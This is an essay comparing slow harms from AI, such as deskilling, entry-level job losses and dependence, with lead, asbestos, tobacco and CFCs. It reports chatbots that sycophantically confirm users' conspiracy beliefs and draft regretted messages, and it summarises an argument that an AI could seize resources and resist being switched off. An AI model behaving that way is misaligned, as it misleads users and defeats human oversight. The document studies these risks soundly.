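In the first kind of actual harm, some people came to believe they were the targets of a conspiracy, and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most of them never expressed any doubt. In the second, people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me."

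The rates of actual harm are probably too low, because few people go back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. The grading, however, could overstate severity. More than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the model may still grade a conversation severe when a person would grade it moderate. Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, assuming other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users.

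Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data come from conversations that users chose to send in with feedback, so the trend may reflect a change in who sent feedback. In the same data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with potential for disempowerment, much as customers were satisfied with leaded gasoline.

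All of this is quite different from losing control of an economy. Sharma and colleagues suggest how one could lead to the other. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if they let AI make the value judgments, more and more of the world's work would reflect values that nobody fully holds. Their study did not test this. It measured something closer to the epistemic erosion that sycophantic chatbots may cause.

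### Young workers

The data on jobs are more relevant to the claim that institutions will stop needing people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent. In the other three it rose by about 10 percent:

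0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 percent when Brynjolfsson and colleagues first measured it, with data up to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses.

The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. As with slow, diffuse harms, there is no identifiable victim, since a graduate who gets no reply to an application cannot know whether AI was the reason. The harm could also have a long latency, since companies that hire few beginners now will have fewer experienced people later. Kulveit and colleagues similarly predicted that employers and workers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace.

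Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including Google economists, disputed the finding as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. In favor of AI as the cause, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. According to SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

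In September 2026, however, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* reported no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the government's monthly household survey. The paper compared June through August 2026 with earlier summers, because recent graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. The rate had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, either. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase.

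Both results could be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data, and the survey does not count her as unemployed. The survey also reaches far fewer people, so it could miss a modest effect.

The gap would be weak evidence of disempowerment even if AI caused all of it. Young workers can lose opportunities while workers as a whole keep their bargaining power, and the economists found little change in base pay. A lasting fall in workers' share of income would be much stronger evidence.

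### Would losing relative power hurt anyone?

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might lose most of their influence and still live well. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth through investments or government payments while AI makes more and more of the decisions. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them.

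There is a good case for not worrying about gradual disempowerment. Luxembourgers are among the richest people in the world, though they have almost no say in how the world economy runs. Most people have never had noticeable power over their government or economy, so they might not notice if humanity's collective share of power shrank. Many would gladly accept that loss if AI cured diseases and ended poverty.

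Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would still lose the ability to direct resources toward ends they chose, and that this would be an enormous loss even if the quality of life never fell. Not everyone will agree that control matters so much for its own sake. The more practical worry is that people without power stay comfortable only as long as those with power allow it. Luxembourg is safe partly because its neighbors gain from trading with it and mostly respect treaties. Whether people with nothing to trade would be equally safe depends again on the doubtful assumption that institutions would go on serving people they didn't need.

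Lead is not a useful precedent here, because having it in the blood benefited no one, whereas people often hand decisions to others, such as doctors and pilots, and are usually better off for it.

### Normal technology or sudden takeover

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the comparison with slow harms, but they expect people to stay in charge of AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to change how they work. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. The risks they take most seriously are gradual and social, such as inequality, concentrated power and declining trust, which they compare to the harms of industrialization. On this view, lead and asbestos are good precedents, because people eventually brought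 those harms under control.

They disagree with Kulveit's group mostly about whether supervision would last. If companies can make more money by letting AI act unsupervised, they may keep supervisors only where the law requires it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to leave no time to change course, which would make the slow precedents a poor guide. Kasirzadeh describes the reasoning behind such views, which is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. An AI with a harmless goal could therefore still have a reason to seize resources and prevent people from switching it off. In nature, a shortage of prey limits the number of predators, but nothing comparable would limit this AI.

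If they are right, attention to gradual harms could do damage by making a calm decade look reassuring. But their claim is hard to test in advance, since they would expect no takeover to have happened yet. People who predict a slow harm that has yet to appear face the same difficulty.

AI could pose both gradual and sudden dangers. A society that had already put AI in charge of its power stations, weapons and news would be easier for a hostile system to take over. Kasirzadeh recommends preparing for both dangers through centralized control over the most advanced systems and a network of separate bodies that watch for accumulating damage in each sector. The disagreement is mainly over how to divide money and attention, nearly all of which Yudkowsky and Soares would spend on stopping superintelligence.

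### How much time would there be?

Most accounts of gradual harm assume that people will be able to keep up with the changes. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which describes several AI harms that make one another worse, states this assumption explicitly. It assumes that AI will speed up change and that people will sometimes fail to adapt, but that the changes will not come within days or weeks.

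Even on that assumption, there may not be decades to respond. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that AI's score on one set of software engineering tests rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, and that close to half of American workers had begun to use AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. The recognition lag was 13 years for CFCs, the shortest of the four cases, and 54 years for lead. If AI could replace most human work within 15 years, a response as fast as the one to CFCs would arrive when the process was nearly over.

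Faster harms are also easier to detect, because a gap that opens in three years stands out more from slow trends in schooling or the economy than one that takes thirty. Researchers can check payroll data every month, whereas the evidence on asbestos came when workers died. Brynjolfsson's team published its first results less than three years after ChatGPT came out, but a year later economists still disagreed about whether AI was responsible.

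## Can dependence on AI be undone as exposure to these chemicals was?

Discovering a harm from AI early would help only if people could then stop it. The history of the four technologies gives some reason for optimism, since ordinary cars no longer burn leaded gasoline and factories have almost stopped making CFCs. But a product's pollution can remain after people stop using it, and cleaning that up doesn't restore the people it harmed. Countries found it easier to give up lead, asbestos and CFCs than to repair the damage. The opposite may well be true of AI, at least where it weakens skills, because people can often relearn a skill but may find it very hard to work without AI.

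### Lead in blood, soil and bone

Blood lead fell quickly. The average among American children aged one to five fell from about 15 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s to 1.3 by 2007–2010, a drop of more than 90 percent. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average for the whole population had fallen by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, while the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by about half. Kessler (2009), in *From Dust to Blood*, attributes the longer decline to lower industrial emissions, the ban on lead in new paint and the end of lead solder in food cans, as well as to the reduction of lead in gasoline.

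The exposure that remains is harder to remove. Wheeler and Brown (2013), in *Blood Lead Levels in Children Aged 1–5 Years*, estimated that 535,000 American children still had 5 micrograms or more in 2007–2010. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has since lowered its follow-up threshold to 3.5 micrograms, which is not a safety limit. The agency bases it on the level that 97.5 percent of young children fall below, so about one child in 40 will exceed it whenever the agency resets it, however low the average goes (Ruckart, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*). Among pregnant women, average blood lead fell from 0.97 micrograms in 2001–2002 to 0.46 in 2013–2014, then stood at 0.53 in 2017–2018, according to *Trends of Blood Lead Levels in US Pregnant Women*. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the decline seems to have stalled.

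Lead does not break down, so much of the lead that cars emitted is still in the ground. In *One in Four US Households Likely Exceed New Soil Lead Guidance Levels*, Filippelli, Dietrich and colleagues (2024) analyzed tens of thousands of soil samples collected by the public. They estimated that nearly 30 million households may exceed the EPA's screening level of 200 parts per million, and that dealing with the problem could cost $290 billion or more. The estimate includes lead from paint, and it may be too high because people who suspect a problem are more likely to send in a sample. Soil does improve slowly. Howard Mielke and colleagues found in 2019 that the median in New Orleans fell from 99 to 54 parts per million over about 15 years.

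People's bodies also go on releasing lead. Blood loses about half its lead in a month or so, but lead stored in bone keeps replacing it. In the 1990s Brian Gulson and colleagues studied women who had moved to Australia, where the lead has a different mix of isotopes from the lead they had absorbed in Europe. Between 45 and 70 percent of the lead in the women's blood came from stores in their bodies.

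Intelligence lost to lead exposure does not seem to come back. In an American trial, 780 toddlers with blood lead between 20 and 44 micrograms per deciliter received either a placebo or succimer, a drug that removes lead from the body. Succimer lowered their blood lead, but the treated children scored no higher on IQ tests than the others three years later or at age seven. In Dunedin, New Zealand, researchers measured blood lead in 565 eleven-year-olds and tested their IQ again at 38. Each additional 5 micrograms per deciliter in childhood was associated with an adult IQ about 1.6 points lower, even after accounting for childhood IQ. The children who grew up with the most leaded gasoline are now middle-aged, and removing lead from the fuel did not restore the IQ points they had already lost.

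### Waiting for the ozone layer

CFCs take so long to leave the air that the ozone layer will need most of a century to heal. CFC-12 lasts about 100 years on average and CFC-11 about 50. If all emissions stopped, the share of a gas left after t years would be:

share left = e^(−t / average lifetime)

After 30 years, about 74 percent of the CFC-12 and 55 percent of the CFC-11 would still be there.

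Governments have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that runs the Montreal Protocol. Yet the amount over Antarctica, which peaked around 2000, has fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic date is 79 years after the treaty. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

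Those dates may slip. The Protocol exempts CFCs and similar gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that this use would shrink. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leakage at 3.6 percent, enough to delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. This use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Manufacturers have also broken the ban. Emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there fell after the findings became public.

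Recovery is also hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a maximum loss more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, and estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the gases had still been at their 2000 peak. Someone who looked only at the hole's size could have concluded in 2025 that the problem was nearly over and in 2026 that the treaty had failed.

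### Quitting smoking and leaving the asbestos trade

Smokers who quit early recover more than the other victims. Doll and colleagues used the 50-year study of British doctors to work out how much longer those who quit lived than those who kept smoking. The table also gives British men's risk of dying of lung cancer by age 75, which Richard Peto and colleagues estimated in 2000.

| Age at quitting | Years of life gained | Men's risk of dying of lung cancer by 75 |
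|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 9 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 6 | 6.0% |
| 60 | 3 | 9.9% |
| Never quit | 0 | 15.9% |

Men who never smoked have about a 0.4 percent risk of dying of lung cancer. A man who quits at 50 avoids most of the risk still ahead of him, but he remains about 15 times as likely to die of the disease as a man who never smoked.

Leaving the asbestos trade does much less for a worker's risk of mesothelioma. In 1982 Julian Peto, Herbert Seidman and Irving Selikoff found that the death rate in several groups of workers rose with roughly the 3.5th power of the time since each man first worked with asbestos. A man 40 years after his first exposure would therefore have about 11 times the death rate of a man 20 years after his:

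(40 / 20)^3.5 ≈ 11

A worker exposed to asbestos could become more likely to fall ill each year, even long after leaving the job. In Britain, more than 2,000 people a year still die of mesothelioma, more than 25 years after the final ban on asbestos.

A country can ban a product and still have to live with it for generations. Most of Britain's asbestos is still in place. A parliamentary committee reported in 2022 that about 300,000 non-domestic buildings contained it and recommended a 40-year deadline for removing it all. The government refused, partly because removal can release fibers that would otherwise stay in place.

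### Why people could give the products up

People could give up lead, CFCs and asbestos because substitutes did the same job and almost nobody's abilities depended on the old products. Drivers who switched to unleaded gasoline could keep the same car. Builders replaced asbestos with glass fiber and mineral wool. Insulators had to learn to handle these materials, but their customers didn't have to learn anything.

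Replacing these chemicals had costs. American carmakers lowered the compression of their engines in the early 1970s so that they could run on unleaded fuel, which somewhat reduced power and mileage, and repair shops needed new equipment to service air conditioners without CFCs. But these were one-time costs that fell mainly on companies.

Cigarettes are a partial exception, because the dependence is in the smoker's own brain and no substitute fully replaced them. Even so, the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from 42 percent in 1965 to about 10 percent. A smoker who quits has to overcome a craving, but his employer doesn't expect him to smoke, and his work doesn't get harder for long when he stops.

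Cars are probably a better comparison for AI. They bring people great benefits and kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and few Americans could give them up even if they wanted to. As more families bought cars, streetcar lines closed, shops moved to the edge of town and zoning laws required so much parking that walking distances grew. About nine in ten American households now have a car. A person in Houston who sells her car loses access to many jobs, even though her great-grandmother managed without one, because the city has since been rebuilt around driving.

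Taking lead out of gasoline was easier than undoing dependence on AI would be, because it changed the fuel and let people keep their cars. Replacing one AI model with another is a similar change. Once offices and schools have adapted to AI, doing without it would be more like giving up cars.

Car dependence can be partly reversed. Traffic killed more than 3,000 people in the Netherlands in 1972, hundreds of them children, and after protests and an oil crisis Dutch governments began to rebuild streets for bicycles. People now make more than a quarter of their trips by bike, and far fewer die on the roads. The change was easier because Dutch towns were compact and many people had never stopped cycling. A country whose suburbs had already spread out would have found it much harder.

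### How a technology becomes entrenched

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much has adapted to it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem cars caused. This was a reasonable judgment, since dust was the harm the commissioners could see.

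AI in schools may fit the dilemma closely. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, most students were already using AI before anyone could have measured the full loss on entrance exams.

Collingridge thought people should prefer technologies that are easy to correct and keep alternatives available so that a mistake would not be permanent, rather than try harder to predict the future. The cost of change also does not always rise with time. The cost of replacing CFCs fell once companies had a reason to develop substitutes.

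The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how a market can lock itself in. Suppose half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and that they arrive one at a time in random order. Each prefers their favorite by an amount p, but either technology becomes more useful by an amount r with every person who adopts it. A buyer abandons their own favorite when the rival's lead is large enough:

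rival's lead > p / r

If p is 10 and r is 1, everyone chooses the same technology from then on once it is 11 buyers ahead. One gets that far ahead after 121 buyers on average, and chance decides which. The winner may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that a worse technology rarely survives just because people already use it. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat the better Dvorak layout because typists had already learned it. They found little good evidence that Dvorak was better, and pointed out that if a switch would pay for itself, somebody has a reason to organize it.

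Their reply works best when two products compete for the same job, as two chatbots do. It is less reassuring when the alternative to AI is people doing the work themselves, because that alternative also gets worse as fewer people choose it. If hardly any radiologists still read scans without software, a hospital that wants to go back has to find teachers as well as staff. DuPont profited from its substitutes for CFCs, but no company owns unaided human work, so none could profit in the same way from organizing a return to it.

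Jonathan Zittrain, the law professor who compared AI to asbestos, described another way to become dependent in a 2019 essay for The New Yorker. People take on what he calls "intellectual debt" when they use something that works without knowing why. Aspirin, for example, was on sale for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Zittrain worries that machine learning produces such answers in large numbers, that systems will act on one another's answers in ways nobody can follow, and that researchers will have less reason to look for explanations. If the tool then fails, or someone wants to stop using it, there may be no theory to use instead.

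Doctors used aspirin successfully before anyone knew how it worked, because trials can show that a drug is safe and effective even when its mechanism is unknown. Researchers can also find the missing explanation later if they keep working on it, and AI may help them. Relying on an unexplained tool is most dangerous when nobody is looking for the explanation and the tool changes faster than researchers can test it.

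### Taking AI away

The best-known evidence that doctors can become dependent on AI comes from a study of four colonoscopy centers in Poland, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen, and afterward the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

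| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

A fall of six percentage points matters because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop cancer later. The researchers suggest that the doctors had grown used to the software's prompts and became less attentive without them.

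The last row of the table makes this explanation less certain, because even with AI, doctors found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived. Something else may have changed too. The centers did 74 percent more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more with or without the software. Patients may also have differed. The study did not follow the doctors to see whether their detection rates recovered with practice, which matters most for reversibility.

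Aviation has a longer record of automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the airplane by hand was mostly intact, even though they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. If AI has a similar effect, people will lose judgment sooner than routine technique, which is worrying because they need judgment to supervise AI.

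Learning a skill missed in school may be harder than regaining one that lapsed in adulthood. The closest evidence comes from the pandemic school closures. American eighth graders' average math score was eight points lower in 2022 than in 2019, and it was no better in 2024. Scores had begun to fall before the pandemic, so the closures can't explain the whole decline, but returning to the classroom did not by itself make up for what students had missed. A student who learned little algebra because AI did her homework could still learn it at 25, but she would need the time and a reason.

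Sudden withdrawals of AI have so far caused short disruptions. On March 31, 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Some of them got around the block, since the use of tools that hide a person's location rose. The same ban today would be a much more informative test, because ChatGPT was only four months old then and few people could have forgotten how to program without it.

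OpenAI encountered a different kind of dependence when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users complained that the change had broken their work routines, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. He later called people's attachment to particular models "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

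The reversal doesn't prove that many people depended on GPT-4o. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, angry customers forced the company to bring the old one back after 79 days, but nobody concluded that they depended on it. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people, and those who had relied on it for company may have been among the hardest hit. But OpenAI was able to withdraw it after giving users six months to switch, and other models were available to them.

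### Can people just switch it off?

Software leaves no dust in the soil, and a company can replace it on every device at once. By this argument, AI is the easiest of these technologies to reverse, because a government could have a dangerous flaw removed within a day of finding it, much faster than anyone could have removed lead from a city's gardens.

Dependence on AI can be undone when a better model is ready to replace a faulty one, or when people still know how to do the work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began hiring people again while there were still plenty of experienced agents to hire.

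Removing bad software can take much longer than writing the replacement, though. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. AI did not cause the failure, and the airlines were only trying to restore the systems they had the day before. A hospital that had reorganized its staff around an AI system would have no earlier way of working to return to.

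The following table gives a rough judgment of where the argument holds.

| Use of AI | If it stopped tomorrow | What would take longer to restore |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot among several | Users could switch within minutes | A companion's familiar manner |
| Customer service | Companies could hire and train agents within months | Little |
| Spotting polyps | Doctors would continue, perhaps missing more | Unaided attention, if the Polish result is right |
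| Homework | Students would do it themselves | Lessons already missed |
| Work that beginners used to do | Senior staff would do it | Experienced workers, who take years to train |

In the last two rows, stopping gets harder with every year of use. The difficulty could grow faster over time, because each institution that comes to rely on AI makes it harder for the others to stop.

People can make dependence on AI easier to undo by continuing to practice without it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when GPS had made the skill seem pointless. It resumed in 2015 because officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. The navy could restart the course fairly easily because the method still worked and the Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

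## How could a slow harm from AI be noticed earlier?

Keeping a skill in practice, as the US Naval Academy does with navigation by the stars, depends on somebody noticing that it is at risk. People eventually noticed the harms of lead, asbestos, tobacco and CFCs with the help of baseline measurements from before exposure, studies that followed people for years, company records, physical traces of exposure, less exposed groups for comparison, and rules about when to act. Some good baseline measurements already exist for AI, and researchers can still create comparison groups. Long studies, outside access to company data and rules for acting on slow harms are much weaker. All three take time to set up, so anyone who waits for signs of harm will probably start them too late.

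### Old tools and their AI counterparts

Researchers have better baselines for AI than they had for lead. Patterson had to work out natural lead levels long after people had contaminated nearly everything with lead, but economists already had payroll records from before ChatGPT. In 2022 and 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tested the literacy, numeracy and problem solving of about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and regions. Few of them could have used a chatbot for long by then. Repeating the test would show whether those skills had changed, but not why, since schooling, migration and aging also affect the average. The test also doesn't measure whether people can tell a true claim from a false one, which matters more for epistemic erosion. Researchers have only scattered older studies as a baseline for that ability.

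Doll and Hill's study of British doctors gave a strong result within five years because many of the doctors had been smoking for decades when it began. A similar study of AI users would take longer, because almost nobody had used a chatbot before late 2022 and exposure is still building up.

Most experiments on chatbots and well-being have been much shorter. Cathy Fang and colleagues assigned about 1,000 people to different kinds of conversation with a chatbot for four weeks. Li and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly. In a three-week study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, talking to a sycophantic chatbot changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions.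 Some effects may show up quickly, but three weeks is too short to tell whether they last.

AI use leaves traces in text. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves," and estimated that AI had helped write at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. Like lead in a tooth, these words provide a measure of exposure that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But they don't measure how AI affected the writers, and writers can delete them. AI also has no known signature effect, meaning a harm that points specifically to AI as the cause. Exam scores, for example, fall for many reasons.

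People who haven't been exposed to AI are getting scarce, but schools and employers can create comparison groups by introducing AI in stages. A school district could give an AI tutoring program to half its schools, chosen at random, and to the rest a year later, which would allow a fair comparison between the two groups during that year. This works for direct use of the program but not for background exposure to AI, because students in the waiting schools still read news chosen by an algorithm and can use a chatbot at home.

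Companies hold the best records of how people use AI, and outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. Without Anthropic's participation, outside researchers could not have studied 1.5 million Claude conversations, and they had no way to check at that scale whether a rival's chatbot did worse. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data, but lawmakers wrote it with social media and search in mind.

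The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a rule set in advance. It requires governments to review their controls against the latest science at least every four years, which helped them tighten the limits repeatedly. A rule can also be too rigid. The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals at any dose, so regulators had to act against saccharin because of the rat studies.

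AI companies have also written rules in advance, but mostly for sudden dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds for how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, the original category closest to epistemic erosion, and said it would handle that risk in other ways.

A comparable rule for a slow harm might commit a school district to restricting AI homework help if closed-book scores in schools that have it fall 0.1 standard deviations below scores in schools still waiting for it. Detecting a gap that small would take at least 1,600 students in each group, and more if the district assigned the help to whole schools rather than individual students. The rule would be easier to adopt before teachers had rebuilt their courses around the help.

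### Why incident reports and single answers miss it

The AI Incident Database collects reports, largely from the news, of events in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed someone. The OECD runs a similar monitor that scans news articles. Both help identify repeated failures, such as chatbots that invent legal cases. But someone whose judgment declined over five years has no single event to report. A similar database for gasoline in 1960 would have listed tanker fires and garage accidents but missed the lead in children's blood. Relying on the news also skews the data toward the dramatic events that editors prefer.

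Counting small failures more carefully would not solve the problem of noticing a slow harm earlier. Li and colleagues point out that an answer can seem more credible simply because the chatbot repeats it, and that details a user shares for separate tasks can reveal far more together. A later reply can also correct an earlier mistake, so a count of bad replies could overstate or understate the harm.

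Tests of single answers can miss a bad pattern. Suppose two roommates separately describe the same quarrel to a chatbot, and it tells each that the other was at fault. A reviewer who saw only one of the conversations might find nothing wrong. Longer test conversations don't help much if the reviewer still grades only the last answer.

### Evaluating use over time

Li and colleagues propose testing chatbots over whole histories of use. Evaluators would change one thing at a time, such as how often a user repeats a worry, the order in which they reveal personal details, how long they pause between sessions, or whether the chatbot has memory. They would check whether the chatbot grows more certain about something still unresolved, brings up a weakness it inferred in a different context, or keeps leaving out relevant alternatives. They would test the product as people use it, since the same model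 can behave differently with memory on or with different company instructions.

Evaluators can run many of these tests cheaply with simulated users, but Li and colleagues warn that simulated distress gives no information about real distress. Claims about effects on people need evidence from people, with separate measures of what the chatbot does, how people use it, and what happens to them. For example, a chatbot may endorse everything a user says, and the user may ask it for more advice, while the user's friendships remain fine.

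If a test or a monitoring program does find a harmful pattern, the remedy should fit it.

| Pattern | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The chatbot keeps confirming one interpretation | Keep the uncertainty visible and invite the user to consider alternatives |
| It keeps using a mistaken assumption about the user | Ask the user to confirm or correct it |
| It carries personal information into an unrelated topic | Ask permission, show the user what it remembers, or block the reuse |
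| Its advice serves a hidden commercial aim | Disclose the aim or change it |

A limit on conversation length, perhaps the most obvious safeguard, would fix none of these. Making chatbots argue with users could backfire. In a 2018 experiment that Li and colleagues cite, Christopher Bail and colleagues found that exposure to opposing political views on social media can increase polarization.

These tests would have been hard to run on lead or cigarettes, because simulating a child who lives beside a road for 20 years would not reveal what lead does to real children. With AI, evaluators can observe in an afternoon how the product behaves toward simulated users. Its effects on real people still take as long to appear, so the tests are better at ruling out bad designs than at showing that a design is safe.

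### What the Red Book settled

Better measurement can also start disputes, as American regulators found in the 1970s. Miranda Bogen describes this in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* Until the late 1960s, federal agencies had mostly dealt with acute poisoning, which shows up within days or weeks. Then new instruments began to detect chemicals at a few parts per billion, and researchers began to suspect that low doses could cause cancer. Agencies had to judge hundreds of chemicals without agreed methods. They made different assumptions and so reached very different estimates from the same studies, and both industry and public interest groups sued.

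Congress had the National Academy of Sciences study the problem, and in 1983 the Academy's committee published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book. It divided risk assessment into four stages, which the table applies to leaded gasoline and to AI homework help.

| Stage | Question | Leaded gasoline | AI homework help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause harm? | Yes, it lowers children's IQ | Probably, for students who outsource the work |
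| Dose-response | How does harm change with dose? | About five IQ points for the first 10 micrograms per deciliter of blood | Larger losses with more hours a week, in one Chinese county |
| Exposure assessment | Who gets how much? | Nearly every American child in the 1970s | About 80 percent of students in that county, by their own account |
| Risk characterization | How much harm in total, and how sure are we? | About 824 million IQ points among Americans alive in 2015 | No reliable national estimate |

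The committee also separated risk assessment, which estimates how large a harm is and how certain that estimate is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. If the same people do both at once, they may adjust the estimate to suit a policy they already want, or present a political choice as a scientific finding. Bogen sees the same danger in AI, where outsiders often can't tell whether a developer's choice of test determined its conclusion that a model is fit for release. She wants companies and governments to state separately how much risk they measured and how much they decided to accept.

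The Red Book made disagreements clearer but did not end them. Assessors still have to make assumptions about low doses, and choosing a cautious one is partly a judgment about how much risk people should bear, so assessment was never fully separate from management. The separation is also at risk. Bogen reports that the EPA's deputy administrator recently told staff to stop using the program that had assessed individual chemicals for nearly 40 years, and to leave that work to the agency's policy offices.

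Bogen cites Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, who thought that the pursuit of more precise estimates could become a permanent reason to put off dealing with harms that victims could already see. She also cites Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, who argued that experts focus on hazard while the public focuses on outrage, and that officials who ignore the outrage lose the trust they need. Bogen applies Sandman's argument to AI companions for children and fake intimate images, which many people find outrageous whatever the experts' estimates. But she accepts that outrage can also draw money away from better-documented harms that few people notice. Slow harms cause little outrage, so Sandman's advice is more likely to lead officials to neglect them than to address them, unless somebody measures them.

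### What the courts have done

American courts have recently tried to decide whether a digital product can do gradual harm. In July 2023 a young woman identified in court only as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, she said that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications made her use their platforms compulsively from the age of six, and that she developed anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers blamed the platforms' design because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what users post.

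On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence had been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Jurors held Meta responsible for 70 percent of the initial $3 million. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

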